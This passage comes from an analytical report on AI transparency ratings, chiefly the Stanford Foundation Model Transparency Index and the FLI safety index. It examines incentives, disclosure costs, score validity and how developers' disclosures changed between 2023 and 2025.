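| They are independent (*k* = 0) | 6 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| They help each other (*k* = −0.5) | 12 → 16 | 12 → 14 |

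In the first row, documentation doubles and safety work halves, although nobody at the company cares less about safety than before. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure and competes with an easily measured one, it can be best not to reward the easily measured one at all.

The argument against grades therefore depends on the sign of *k*, which probably differs between indicators. Lawyers can write a whistleblower policy without taking any time from the people who test models. If those testers have to spend weeks preparing their results for publication, they have less time for testing. And a company that wants credit for publishing test results has to run the tests first, so that grade encourages safety work.

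### Equal points, unequal costs

Effort can also shift within a checklist, because Stanford's equally weighted indicators take very different amounts of work. Suppose a developer has 30 working days to spend on its score and faces the following choices (the costs are invented):

| Disclosure | Days of work | Points | Points per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the main distribution channels | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
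| Describe the stages of the model's release | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Explain how it enforces its usage policy | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Publish a whistleblower policy | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Publish code and prompts so that others can repeat its risk tests | 25 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Measure the overlap between training and test data | 30 | 1 | 0.03 |

The first four disclosures take eight days and earn four points. The remaining 22 days are not enough for either of the last two disclosures, so a developer that cares only about its score stops there. If it measured the overlap instead, it would use all 30 days and earn one point.

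Measuring the overlap between a model's training data and test questions is valuable because if the model saw the questions during training, a high score could reflect memory more than ability. The same applies to tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. In 2025, all 13 companies in the Stanford index earned the points for publishing terms of use and a change log, which lists updates to the model, but none adequately disclosed the overlap.

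The results on testing also show fewer companies disclosing as the task gets harder:

| Subject | Companies that list what they considered or did | Companies that publish test results | Companies that publish enough for others to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Capabilities are the exception. Twelve companies published results, but only seven listed the abilities they had deliberately trained for. Cost can't explain that, but marketing can, since good results help sell a model. Wan and colleagues add that publishing results on risk could expose a company to lawsuits. The 2024 edition shows a similar drop on risks, where 12 of 14 developers described them but only four evaluated the harm people could do by deliberately misusing the model. Bommasani and colleagues observed that developers sometimes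 disclosed only what was "least onerous".

The theory would predict all this, but that doesn't show that the index caused it. A company's lawyers would insist on terms of use even if nobody had ever graded AI developers, and six of the 13 companies did not write a report for Stanford in 2025. To show that the index drew effort away from safety, researchers would need evidence on how companies' staff spend their time.

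### What the scores measure

A grade is valid to the extent that it measures what people think it measures. The Stanford team says plainly that its index does not measure responsibility, but readers who care about safety may still take a high score as reassurance. The index has 26 safety indicators if we add the question about risk thresholds, which Stanford files under release, to the 25 counted earlier. Many of the 26 concern policies and channels, such as a bug bounty or a way for users to send feedback. Only 11 deal directly with the model's risks, steps to reduce them in the model itself, or the thresholds, and a developer could fail all 11 and still score 89 out of 100.

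The published results allow a rough check. Ten of those 11 indicators make up Stanford's "risks" and "model mitigations" groups. The table shows each company's score on those ten, its total score, and its average from the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index if it has one.

| Company | Stanford total, 2025 | Risks and mitigations, out of 10 | FLI average, 2026 (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | – |
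| Writer | 72 | 4 | – |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | – |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | 2.66 |
| Google | 41 | 3 | 2.01 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | – |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | – |
| xAI | 14 | 0 | 0.65 |

OpenAI ranks seventh overall but ties for second on risks and mitigations. Writer discloses less about risk than OpenAI, even though its total score is more than twice as high. Someone using total scores to find the companies most open about safety would correctly pick IBM but wrongly pick Writer.

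A company's total also depends on who wrote its report. Companies that wrote their own averaged 54 points, and those whose reports the Stanford team prepared averaged 25. Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that a developer can satisfy only by making something public, such as its model weights or terms of use. On those, the averages were 4.6 and 3.5 out of 6, a much smaller gap. The companies that wrote their own reports are probably more open, but by less than one would infer from their totals.

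The FLI index has a different kind of validity problem. Two of its 37 indicators record how companies responded to the Future of Life Institute's own campaigns or requests, and one of these gives credit for answering its survey. The institute explains why most of its indicators matter, but for this one it says only that the survey lets companies disclose more. The five companies that answered took the top five places in 2026. Their answers may have given reviewers more to credit, or companies with better practices may be more willing to answer.

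The other indicator records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organized. The rationale is that an endorsement publicly commits the signer to restraint, especially when it comes from a company's leaders. Only one chief executive among the nine companies had signed, Peng Zhang of the Chinese developer Z.ai. Z.ai had no published safety framework and received an F for existential safety, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company does. The two indicators also don't seem to have raised Z.ai's grade for information sharing much. It received a D, the same as Alibaba, which had neither answered the survey nor signed.

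The institute's grades also let us compare disclosure with safety in use, because its current harms grade is based partly on outside tests of the models. Anthropic did best on both current harms and information sharing, and Mistral was at or near the bottom on both. Meta, however, got a better grade than Alibaba and Z.ai for information sharing (D+ against D) and a worse one for current harms (D− against C−). Disclosure and safety seem to be loosely correlated, but the evidence is weak because there are only nine companies and reviewers who admire one part of a company's record may grade the rest more generously.

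### When raters disagree

Eight companies appear in both indices, which rank them in a fairly similar order. The rank correlation is about 0.79, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. Both place Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the top three. But the FLI index leaves out IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the companies whose ratings from a disclosure checklist and a panel of safety experts might differ most.

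Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record agree less. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six ESG raters and found correlations between pairs of raters of 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. Those are ordinary correlations of scores across hundreds of companies, so the comparison with eight AI developers is loose. The paper attributes 56% of the disagreement to raters assessing the same topic and reaching different answers, 38% to raters including different topics, and only 6% to raters giving topics different weights.

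When two raters cover different things or weight them differently, they usually have different aims, and neither need be wrong. DeepSeek, for example, comes fourth of the eight companies in the Stanford index and seventh in the FLI index. Stanford gave it points for describing its model's design and the computers that trained it, which FLI doesn't grade. FLI looked for a safety framework, and DeepSeek hadn't published one. A researcher studying how DeepSeek built its model can reasonably prefer Stanford's ranking, and an official worried about catastrophic risks can prefer FLI's.

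Differences in measurement are more worrying, though they don't always mean somebody made a mistake. One rater may assess whistleblower protection by reading the policy, and another by looking at how the company has treated people who complained. The institute does both, and found that Meta had a reasonable policy but undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company. The gap between xAI's scores in the Stanford index and the *AI Transparency Atlas* is harder to interpret, because the two exercises differed in many other ways.

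BloomZ is a cleaner case, because Stanford and its critics scored the same model on the same 100 indicators and differed by more than 30 points. Part of the gap came from errors, such as overlooking who owned the computers, and part from a dispute over whether a license counts as a usage policy, which more careful searching would not have settled. Stanford's two scorers agreed on 85% of their decisions that year, but two people working from the same incomplete file can agree and both be wrong.

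## The view that grades are too weak against the costs of disclosure

Supporters and critics of grades both expect developers to work for better ones. Others doubt that developers care enough about a grade to change much for it. On this view, disclosure is a business decision in which a developer weighs a slightly better score against the secrets it would give away, the lawsuits it might invite and the staff time it would use.

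People who accept this view draw different conclusions from it. Some developers argue that withholding information is often the right decision, so a low grade doesn't show that anything is wrong. Policy advocates conclude that a grade needs backing from someone with more power, such as a large customer, an auditor or a regulator.

When the Stanford team invited companies to take part in its 2025 index, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. Wan and colleagues report reasons companies gave for declining, but not which company gave which. One said its team was too busy to write a report, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit firms that sell to businesses, and another that it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Those three companies named above don't appear in the final table, so they didn't receive a low score for declining.

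### The reasons developers give

The reports behind the 2025 scores record why some companies left questions unanswered. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information is proprietary and withheld to protect "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged withholding information on 33 indicators and Google on 30. Google's reasons were more specific than Anthropic's and therefore easier to test. The examples below come from Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

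| Google's reason | Information withheld | What would have earned the point | Developers that earned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and reverse engineering | Computation used in the final training run | One significant figure | IBM, Writer |
| Data poisoning | Main public datasets used in training | Names of the five largest | IBM, possibly others |
| Confidential business information | Cost of building the model | One significant figure | IBM, Writer |
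| No standard way to measure it | Energy used in the final training run | A rough estimate and the method | IBM, Writer |

Google's case is most convincing on computation. It argues that a competitor who knew the amount of computation, the number of weights and the make-up of the training data could combine them to work out its approach. Even with Stanford's single significant figure, a developer that reports 5 × 10²⁵ operations tells its rivals that the true number is between 4.5 and 5.5 × 10²⁵. However, rivals already have some idea from the outside estimates that the research group Epoch AI publishes.

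IBM and Writer published the figure, but they had less to protect. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues found that developers whose models were thought to have used the most computation disclosed the least about it. IBM's openness is therefore weak evidence of how much the same disclosure would harm Google.

A company's own earlier answers make a better comparison. In 2024, OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, and AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2025, neither company gave this information for its newer models. Secrets about newer models may be worth more, which might explain why AI21 didn't say how much data it used. It is harder to see what OpenAI gains by withholding the name of a supplier it had already named, especially when nine of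 the 13 companies disclosed theirs.

Data poisoning means planting material that will make a model misbehave if its developer trains on it. An attacker could use a complete list of Google's sources, but one of Stanford's sample answers names only Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and one other dataset. Google already tells website owners which crawlers it uses and how to block them, so attackers know they can reach its training data through the web. Google also withheld the size of its training data, the mix of languages and the sources it licenses, without giving a security reason for any of them.

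Google said that a cost figure could expose its research investments and product plans. A rounded total would reveal little about either. IBM split its $10 million cost into $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding the best training settings, the final pre-training run and post-training. A rival might learn something from that breakdown, but Stanford's rule didn't require it.

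Google has a point about energy, since there is no standard method and readers will compare the figures. AI21's 2024 estimate of its carbon emissions ran from 2 to 300 tons. Still, Stanford accepts an estimate, and its sample answer needs only one sum:

5 × 10²⁵ operations ÷ 3.74 × 10²¹ operations per megawatt-hour ≈ 13,000 megawatt-hours

which rounds to 10,000. Google could do the same for its own chips. The difficulty is that a competitor could then run the sum backwards and estimate the amount of computation, which Google also wants to keep secret.

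Most of these reasons concern data, computing and money, and they do little to justify withholding safety test results. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for what goes into a model, yet both published test results on risks and on how well their safeguards work. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other things.

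The case for keeping the test questions themselves private is better. Google says it withholds its safety prompts even from the team building the model, to prevent overfitting, which here means tuning the model to pass one particular test. Publishing the prompts would make such tuning easier. Stanford's indicator on repeating risk tests requires this kind of publication, so a developer could have a good safety reason for failing it.

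Anthropic also questioned whether some disclosures are worth making. It says in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* that naming the sources of licensed data "does not necessarily make the development more responsible". This is true, and a fair objection to treating every point scored as progress. Artificial Analysis, which does not presume an optimal level of openness in its index, accepts that some data may be suitable for training but not for disclosure.

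### Lawsuits and launch dates

Wan and colleagues suggest two reasons beyond those in their summary of Google's explanations. One is copyright litigation over training data, where a list of datasets could help authors and publishers prove their case. Anthropic settled one such lawsuit for $1.5 billion. IBM uses the same disclosure as a selling point, and its advertising contrasts its models with others "trained on pirated data".

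The other is liability for risks that a developer admits. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, add that bad news about a product's risks also reduces demand, so firms prefer to publish good news. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that results on responsible-AI benchmarks are rare for the most advanced models. But the law can also encourage disclosure. Wan and colleagues point out that published terms of use can help a developer defend itself in court.

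Writing a safety report can also delay a launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without the report that normally accompanies a model. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke a promise Google had made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models. Google called the accusation "inaccurate" and published a six-page model card, with a fuller technical report to follow. Fortune also quoted Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who wrote on X that the "meager" card was part of "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

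If a public promise to a government didn't get the report out on launch day, a point in an index probably wouldn't either. Stanford's indicator on risk results does require developers to publish them at the same time as the model. Google failed it, but Stanford CRFM attributed this to a lack of precise results for most of the risks and didn't mention the delay.

### Adding a cost to the unravelling example

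In the earlier example of unravelling, disclosure was free and the whole audience drew conclusions from silence. Suppose instead that disclosing costs a developer *c*, measured in the same points as the quality of its testing, and that only a share *s* of the audience reacts to what developers disclose or withhold. The rest treat every developer alike.

Let *t* be the quality below which developers stay silent. As before, the people who react estimate a silent developer at *t*/2. A developer of quality *q* therefore gains *s*(*q* − *t*/2) by disclosing, and pays *c*. For a developer exactly at the cut-off, the two are equal:

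*s*(*t* − *t*/2) = *c*, so *t* = 2*c*/*s*

| Cost of disclosing (*c*) | Share that reacts (*s*) | Cut-off (2*c*/*s*) | Developers that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any above zero | 0 | All |
| 20 | 1 | 40 | Those above 40 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 80 | Those above 80 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 120 | None |

In the last row, the cut-off is higher than the best possible quality. Even a developer with perfect testing would gain only 0.5 × (100 − 50) = 25 points by disclosing, which is less than the cost of 30.

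A public grade makes more people notice silence, which raises *s*. Suppose it raises *s* from 0.5 to 0.6. If disclosure costs 20, the cut-off falls from 80 to about 67, and some more developers disclose. If it costs 30, the cut-off falls from 120 to 100, and still nobody discloses. The same grade can therefore increase disclosure when the cost is low but have no visible effect when it is high.

Silence is also weaker evidence of carelessness when disclosure is costly. The developer in the third row is rated 75 and is not careless. It stays silent even though the people who react assume it rates 40, because disclosing would gain it 17.5 points, less than the disclosure cost of 20.

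As AI makes more money, a developer's secrets become more valuable and *c* rises. Its reputation may become more valuable too, and if both double, the cut-off doesn't move. Developers disclose less only if their secrets gain value faster than their reputations. That seems likely for training methods, which researchers once published to build their reputations and companies now guard from competitors. It is less obvious for safety tests, since a developer with more customers also has more to lose if those customers stop trusting it.

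The share that reacts probably differs between markets. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask questions than a person using a chatbot. In the 2025 Stanford index, the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 23. The groups are small, though, and Amazon scored only 39 despite selling to businesses.

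Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) attributes the wide spread in scores to how much each company chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. IBM earned every point for disclosing what goes into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. But a company's choice may reflect its own incentives. IBM's models are easier to document than Google's, and its customers want the documentation.

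The model also helps explain why the two camps disagree. Fishman and Hagerty (2003), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure in Markets with Informed and Uninformed Customers*, note that in the standard theory, either sellers disclose voluntarily or nobody would prefer that disclosure be mandatory. They then consider a market where some customers can't understand what a seller discloses. If too few customers understand, sellers may not disclose. Mandatory disclosure then helps the customers who understand, doesn't affect the others and harms the seller.

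A developer that defends secrecy is in effect saying that *c* is high, while an advocate of regulation is in effect saying that *s* is low. Both can be right, but about different information. Few people could use either a list of datasets or the results of a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, but publishing the list is more likely to get the developer sued.

### How a grade could enter people's decisions

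If too few people react, a rater has to find out why. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 policies that require organizations to publish information, from nutrition labels to reports on toxic pollution. They found that such policies work only when the information becomes part of how people already make decisions. Users have to act on it, and then the organizations that disclosed it have to notice and change what they do.

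Even then, the policy can fail. A shopper who reads the label on a packet of cookies might switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, and end up no healthier.

According to Fung and colleagues, users act on information only if it is valuable to them, fits their routines and is easy to understand.

People value a grade only if they have a choice to make. A transparency score is of little use to an office worker whose employer has already picked the chatbot, just as a hygiene rating is of little use in a town with one restaurant. Even people who have a choice will value a grade only if they think it contains information they need.

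Whether a grade fits into people's routines depends largely on when and where they see it. Diners in Los Angeles see a hygiene grade at the restaurant door, just as they decide whether to go in. The Stanford team asked companies to choose their flagship models as of May 2025 and published the scores that December. It scored OpenAI's o3, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the scores came out. Artificial Analysis's openness scores fit customers' routines better because they appear alongside the performance comparisons that customers use to choose a model.

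Letter grades are easier to understand than the safety sheets that American employers must provide on hazardous chemicals. Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained. But they warn that a simple rating substitutes the rater's values for the reader's, and is unlikely to work if people don't trust the rater.

Developers then have to notice that the grade matters to customers. If a customer leaves OpenAI for a rival with a better grade, OpenAI sees the lost sale but may think price was the reason. If a customer writes its disclosure requirements into a contract, the developer knows that disclosure matters to that customer. Fung and colleagues observe that people often rely on others, such as travel agents, to make decisions for them, and that information must then suit those agents' routines. For AI grades, a company's purchasing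 department may be a more useful audience than the public.

A large buyer or a regulator can also penalize developers for staying silent. In the model, a penalty *p* lowers the cut-off to 2(*c* − *p*)/*s*. With *c* at 30 and *s* at 0.5, a penalty of 10 lowers the cut-off from 120 to 80. A penalty of 30 makes every developer disclose, even if nobody else reacts. An auditor can instead lower the cost of disclosure, because a developer can show the auditor its training data without showing its competitors. IBM does this, according to Stanford HAI. The public then has to trust the auditor's conclusions, because it can't see the data.

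The Stanford team doesn't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most neglected topics, and suggests that governments consider intervening. But the costs that keep developers silent also give them a reason to fight a disclosure law. In *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, a chapter of their book, Fung and colleagues explain that such laws impose costs on a few organizations, which therefore have more reason to organize than the large public that shares the benefits. When Congress required nutrition labels in 1990, the food industry won exemptions for restaurants and fast-food outlets, although their food was often especially high in harmful fats.

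## Did developers disclose more after the Stanford index scored them?

The Stanford index has scored some of the same companies three times, so it is the longest direct record of how AI developers respond to public grades on disclosure. The average score rose from 37 points out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to just under 41 in December 2025. The companies, the questions and the people writing the answers all changed between editions, and each change affected the average, so the averages alone don't show how much developers' openness changed.

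Only six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | +41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | +27 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | +10 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | +1 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −13 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −23 |
| Average of the six | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | +7.2 |

Wan and colleagues give two different 2025 scores for Anthropic (43 and 46) and for Meta (28 and 31). The table uses the higher scores, which match the chart in Stanford HAI's 2026 report and are the only ones that produce the published average of 40.69.

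Amazon and AI21 had the lowest scores of the six developers in 2023 and made the largest gains, as supporters of public grades would expect. But they would also expect gains to last and leaders to stay open, and Meta and OpenAI fell from the top of this group to the bottom.

### Why scores rose in 2024

The 2024 edition kept the same 100 indicators and standard for earning a point. The main change was that companies wrote their own reports. The Stanford team approached 19 developers, and 14 agreed to write one.

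Bommasani and colleagues tracked which answers contained information that was not already public. The average developer released new information on 16.6 indicators and earned 14.2 points for it. Without those points, the average score would have been about 44, only seven points higher than in 2023. Several things could explain the remaining seven points. Companies could point to documents the team had missed the first time, most entered newer models, and the list of companies had changed.

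So roughly two-thirds of the rise came from newly public information. This is the best evidence in the three editions that the index can get developers to disclose more, although the information varied a lot in value.

Six companies revealed for the first time how much computation they had used to train their models, and four revealed how much energy. Developers' share of the available points on computing rose from 17% to 51%. AI21 published its first model card for Jurassic-2 while the index team was preparing the index. The largest number of new answers, however, concerned the workers who label and write training data, and many of these were statements that the company did not use such workers. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had released a tool for detecting text written by its models, then taken it down because it was not accurate enough.

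The score also leaves out some new disclosures. The average developer gave new information on about two indicators without earning a point. Several companies, for example, told the Stanford team that their data workers earned more than the local minimum wage, which was too vague to count.

Three companies entered the same model in both years, so a change of model cannot explain their results. AI21 gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. New information accounted for about half of AI21's final 75 points. AI21 had been near the bottom of the table and was willing to publish a great deal once asked. OpenAI, which had been near the top, published almost nothing more.

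The eight developers scored in both 2023 and 2024 gained 19 points on average. Almost three-quarters of the total gain came from AI21, Amazon and the entry for Hugging Face and its partners. The Hugging Face entry rose 32 points, but its 2023 score was for BloomZ and its 2024 score was for StarCoder, which came from a different research collaboration, so the gain doesn't show one developer becoming more open.

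Scores improved on every subject except access to training data, where developers' share of the points fell from 20% to 7%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the fall to the legal risk of revealing copyrighted, private or illegal material. Letting developers write their own reports did not make them more open on this subject.

### Why the average fell in 2025

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, nine were unchanged, 36 were reworked, and 55 were new. Many of the reworked indicators are stricter, but a few are easier. For example, a company now has to name only its five largest sources of data instead of all of them. The index probably became harder overall. The team could have measured how much harder by scoring the 2024 reports on the new criteria, but Wan and colleagues give no such figures.

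Fewer companies also took part. Stanford CRFM says that seven of the 23 companies it contacted (30%) agreed to write reports, down from 14 of 19 (74%) in 2024. All seven had written reports before. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists them as IBM, Writer, AI21, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft had written a report in 2024 but declined to write another, and Stability AI did not reply.

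StarCoder, the highest scorer of 2024, was also missing from the new edition. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63 points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

Comparing only the companies that appear in both editions therefore gives a very different picture:

| Companies compared | Average, 2024 | Average, 2025 | Change |
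|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scored that year | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About 11 points of the 17-point fall in the overall average score came from the team scoring a different set of companies. Among companies that were scored and wrote their own reports both times, the average barely changed, even though the questions were probably harder.

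The average stayed stable because gains at two of the seven companies, IBM (31 points) and Writer (16 points), roughly offset declines at the other five. The median, the score of the company in the middle, dropped from 56 to 41. Saying that nothing changed would be as misleading as saying that the whole industry became 17 points less open.

The other two of the nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote reports in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to compile reports for them from public sources. Company-written reports scored about twice as high on average as the ones the team compiled. The gap was widest on the indicators about what goes into a model. On 59% of those indicators, the only companies to earn a point had written their own reports. An outsider is unlikely to find, for instance, a chart of how a company organizes the staff who build its model.

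Mistral lost 37 points, including all 15 it had earned for data, computing and the other ingredients of its model. Anthropic lost five. Its staff corresponded extensively with the Stanford team after receiving a draft score, so the company did some of the work that a report would have required. Mistral's larger loss could mean that it became more secretive, stopped helping the raters, or both.

### What developers stopped disclosing

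The nine unchanged indicators allow a fairer comparison. If the same company answers the same question in both years, neither a stricter standard nor a new list of companies can explain a worse answer. Wan and colleagues describe several such cases, and some others that concern reworked indicators:

| Company | Disclosed in 2024 | Disclosed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Amount of training data, computation, energy use and carbon emissions | None of these |
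| AI21 Labs | 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips used in training | About 1,500 chips, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as its computing provider | No provider named |
| OpenAI | How it detects misuse, and when it warns, suspends or bans users | A remark that the model can refuse to make an image that may break the rules |
| Meta | 16,000 Nvidia chips used in training | Type of chip and total hours of use, but not the number of chips |
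| Meta | Categories of content that its model should not produce | No such list |
| Amazon | How it labels new versions of a model and warns customers about them | A statement that it does not publish this, plus a label for each model's stage of life |
| Mistral | Model weights | Weights withheld for its new flagship model |

All these companies except Mistral wrote their own reports in both years. They had the chance to supply the missing information, so the raters did not simply overlook it.

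In most cases, the companies disclosed a piece of information about one flagship model but not about the next. For example, OpenAI's 2024 answers were about GPT-4, and its 2025 answers were about o3. The companies did not withdraw what they had already published.

Some of the losses are also less serious than they look. Meta no longer says how many chips it used, but it says that training took 7.38 million chip-hours on chips that each draw up to 700 watts. Multiplying the two gives about 5,200 megawatt-hours, a better guide to energy use than the old figure of 16,000 chips. AI21's missing energy figure is a clearer loss. In 2024 it reported using 570 to 760 megawatt-hours. Bommasani and colleagues give its emissions estimate as 200 to 300 tons, while Wan and colleagues print 2 to 300 tons, which looks like a misprint. In 2025 AI21 instead referred readers to its cloud providers' sustainability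 programs.

Two items in the table directly concern safety. OpenAI had described how it used human reviewers and automated filters for GPT-4 and penalized users who repeatedly asked for forbidden content. It gave much less detail in its document on o3. Meta had listed the kinds of content that Llama 2 was supposed to avoid, such as help with terrorism and unqualified medical advice. It published no similar list for Llama 4, and no technical report.

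Wan and colleagues connect these changes to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market, which is plausible. But without a count of the gains and losses on the nine unchanged indicators, their examples don't show how common such losses are. The examples are evidence against the idea that disclosure is hard to reverse. OpenAI did not name its computing provider, even though readers can compare its old answers with its new ones.

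### The record on safety

Companies made these disclosures about safety in 2025:

| Disclosure | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Listed the risks they considered | 9 |
| Described how they protect the model's weights from theft | 8 |
| Published thresholds for deciding when a risk is too high | 7 |
| Named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Explained which safeguard addresses which risk | 5 |
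| Tested risks before release and published results on release | 4 |
| Published results on how well their safeguards work | 3 |

Only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published risk results when they released their models. All but AI21 also reported how well their safeguards worked. Most companies did not make these disclosures, which let an outsider judge whether a model is dangerous.

Safety disclosure improved between 2023 and 2024, when the questions were the same. The average developer gained 1.6 of the seven points available on risks. The change from 2024 to 2025 is harder to measure because the team merged several groups of questions. On safeguards built into the model, companies earned 31% of the points in 2024 and 37% in 2025, but the 2025 figure is also 31% without a new question about the theft of model weights. The match is partly luck, since the companies and the wording had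 changed, but disclosure about safeguards shows no sign of the steep fall in the overall average.

Companies' answers about the theft of model weights are the clearest case of the index bringing out new safety information. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. In 2023 many American developers promised the White House that they would protect their weights. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and two members of the Stanford team found that 11 of 16 companies that had made the promise had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were keeping it. Wan and colleagues found a better record among their 13 companies, and say this is because the index led some of them to make new disclosures.

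The two groups of companies are not the same, so the numbers are not enough to determine how much of the improvement was due to the index. The companies may also have been protecting their weights well already and only started to describe what they did. Even so, academics' questions seem to have prompted some developers to disclose information they had not offered after making a promise to the government. Answering the question about protecting weights also carried little risk, because a company could describe its protections in general terms without helping a thief, whereas publishing bad results from a risk test could hurt sales or invite a lawsuit.

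### IBM and the crowded middle

In 2024, IBM scored 64 points and Meta scored 60. In 2025, IBM's score rose to 95, the highest in the history of the index, while Meta's fell to 31.

IBM lost only five points, two of them for things that no company disclosed: the overlap between training data and test questions, and the code and prompts needed to repeat tests of the model's safeguards. IBM earned every point about the model itself that any company earned. It also earned six points that no other company did. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, and Stanford HAI notes that only IBM described its training data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it.

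Wan and colleagues treat IBM, Writer and AI21 as evidence that an index can improve companies' incentives. IBM does seem to have written its answers for the index, since they closely follow the team's sample answers. On risk, for instance, IBM put its test results in the report, with separate scores between 0.81 and 0.87 for seven kinds of harm. But the results Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, and they graded Granite 3.3.

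IBM's reasons for making the effort are less clear. The index may have given the company a convenient place to publish information that its business customers already wanted. If so, IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions, but not that a public grade would persuade a company with different customers to do the same.

The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) behaved very differently from IBM. The earlier editions show that their cluster in the middle of the table formed gradually:

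| The five forum members | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 12 (Amazon) | 41 (Amazon) | 31 (Meta) |
| Highest score | 54 (Meta) | 60 (Meta) | 46 (Anthropic) |
| Gap between them | 42 | 19 | 15 |
| Average | 38.0 | 49.6 | 38.4 |

After two years of public scoring, the average score for these five companies was almost the same as at the start. The gap between them had shrunk by nearly two-thirds because Amazon's score rose and Meta's and OpenAI's fell.

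This pattern fits the theory that large companies mainly want to avoid coming last. Meta got good publicity for leading the table in 2023, but either did not value this enough to keep its lead or had stronger reasons to disclose less. The new questions may also have moved the scores closer together without any change in the companies' attitudes.

Coordination is a less likely explanation. Amazon and Meta joined the forum only in May 2024, and Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it arranges what its members disclose. The members also reached similar totals in different ways. Google scored two points more than Amazon, earning ten that Amazon didn't and missing eight that Amazon earned. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are not members, matched on 88. Meta matched none of the other four members on more than 68.

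### What the index itself changed

In the journal version of the 2024 paper, Bommasani and colleagues say that the index "likely contributes" to the improvements they found. There is good evidence that the index gets companies to publish information by asking for it, but much less evidence that being ranked in public changes how open a company is.

Eight of the 14 developers in the 2024 edition had also been scored in 2023, and the other six were new. The eight averaged only about one point more than the newcomers, who averaged 57.5. The comparison is rough, but if a public grade had pushed companies to improve, the returning developers should have been well ahead, because they had seen their weak points and argued with the raters about them.

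The two groups differed in ways that could have affected their scores. The newcomers could read the first edition and learn from other companies' mistakes. Three of the six newcomers also released their model's weights, compared with three of the eight previously graded companies, and companies that release weights tend to score higher. Still, the newcomers did about as well as the others the first time they received the list of questions.

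The 2025 reply period supports the same conclusion. The average score rose by 9.71 points while companies were replying to their draft scores. The public had not yet seen the scores, so the pressure came from the drafts and from knowing that the scores would be published.

Some of those 9.71 points came from companies explaining statements that were already public. Wan and colleagues do not separate these points from those for new disclosures, although the 2024 paper did. The figure is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much new information the replies produced.

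Some of the new information would probably not be public without the index. In 2024, companies published facts in their Stanford reports that appeared nowhere else. In 2025, AI21, IBM and Writer disclosed how they organize the staff working on their models, which probably no one else would have asked them to do. The index is also partly responsible for the new disclosures about protecting model weights.

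The fall in participation limits how far the index can be credited with any broader effect. A company that wrote its own report could expect a higher score, yet 16 of the 23 companies the index team approached did not write one. If many developers were worried about their rank, more of them would presumably have done so.

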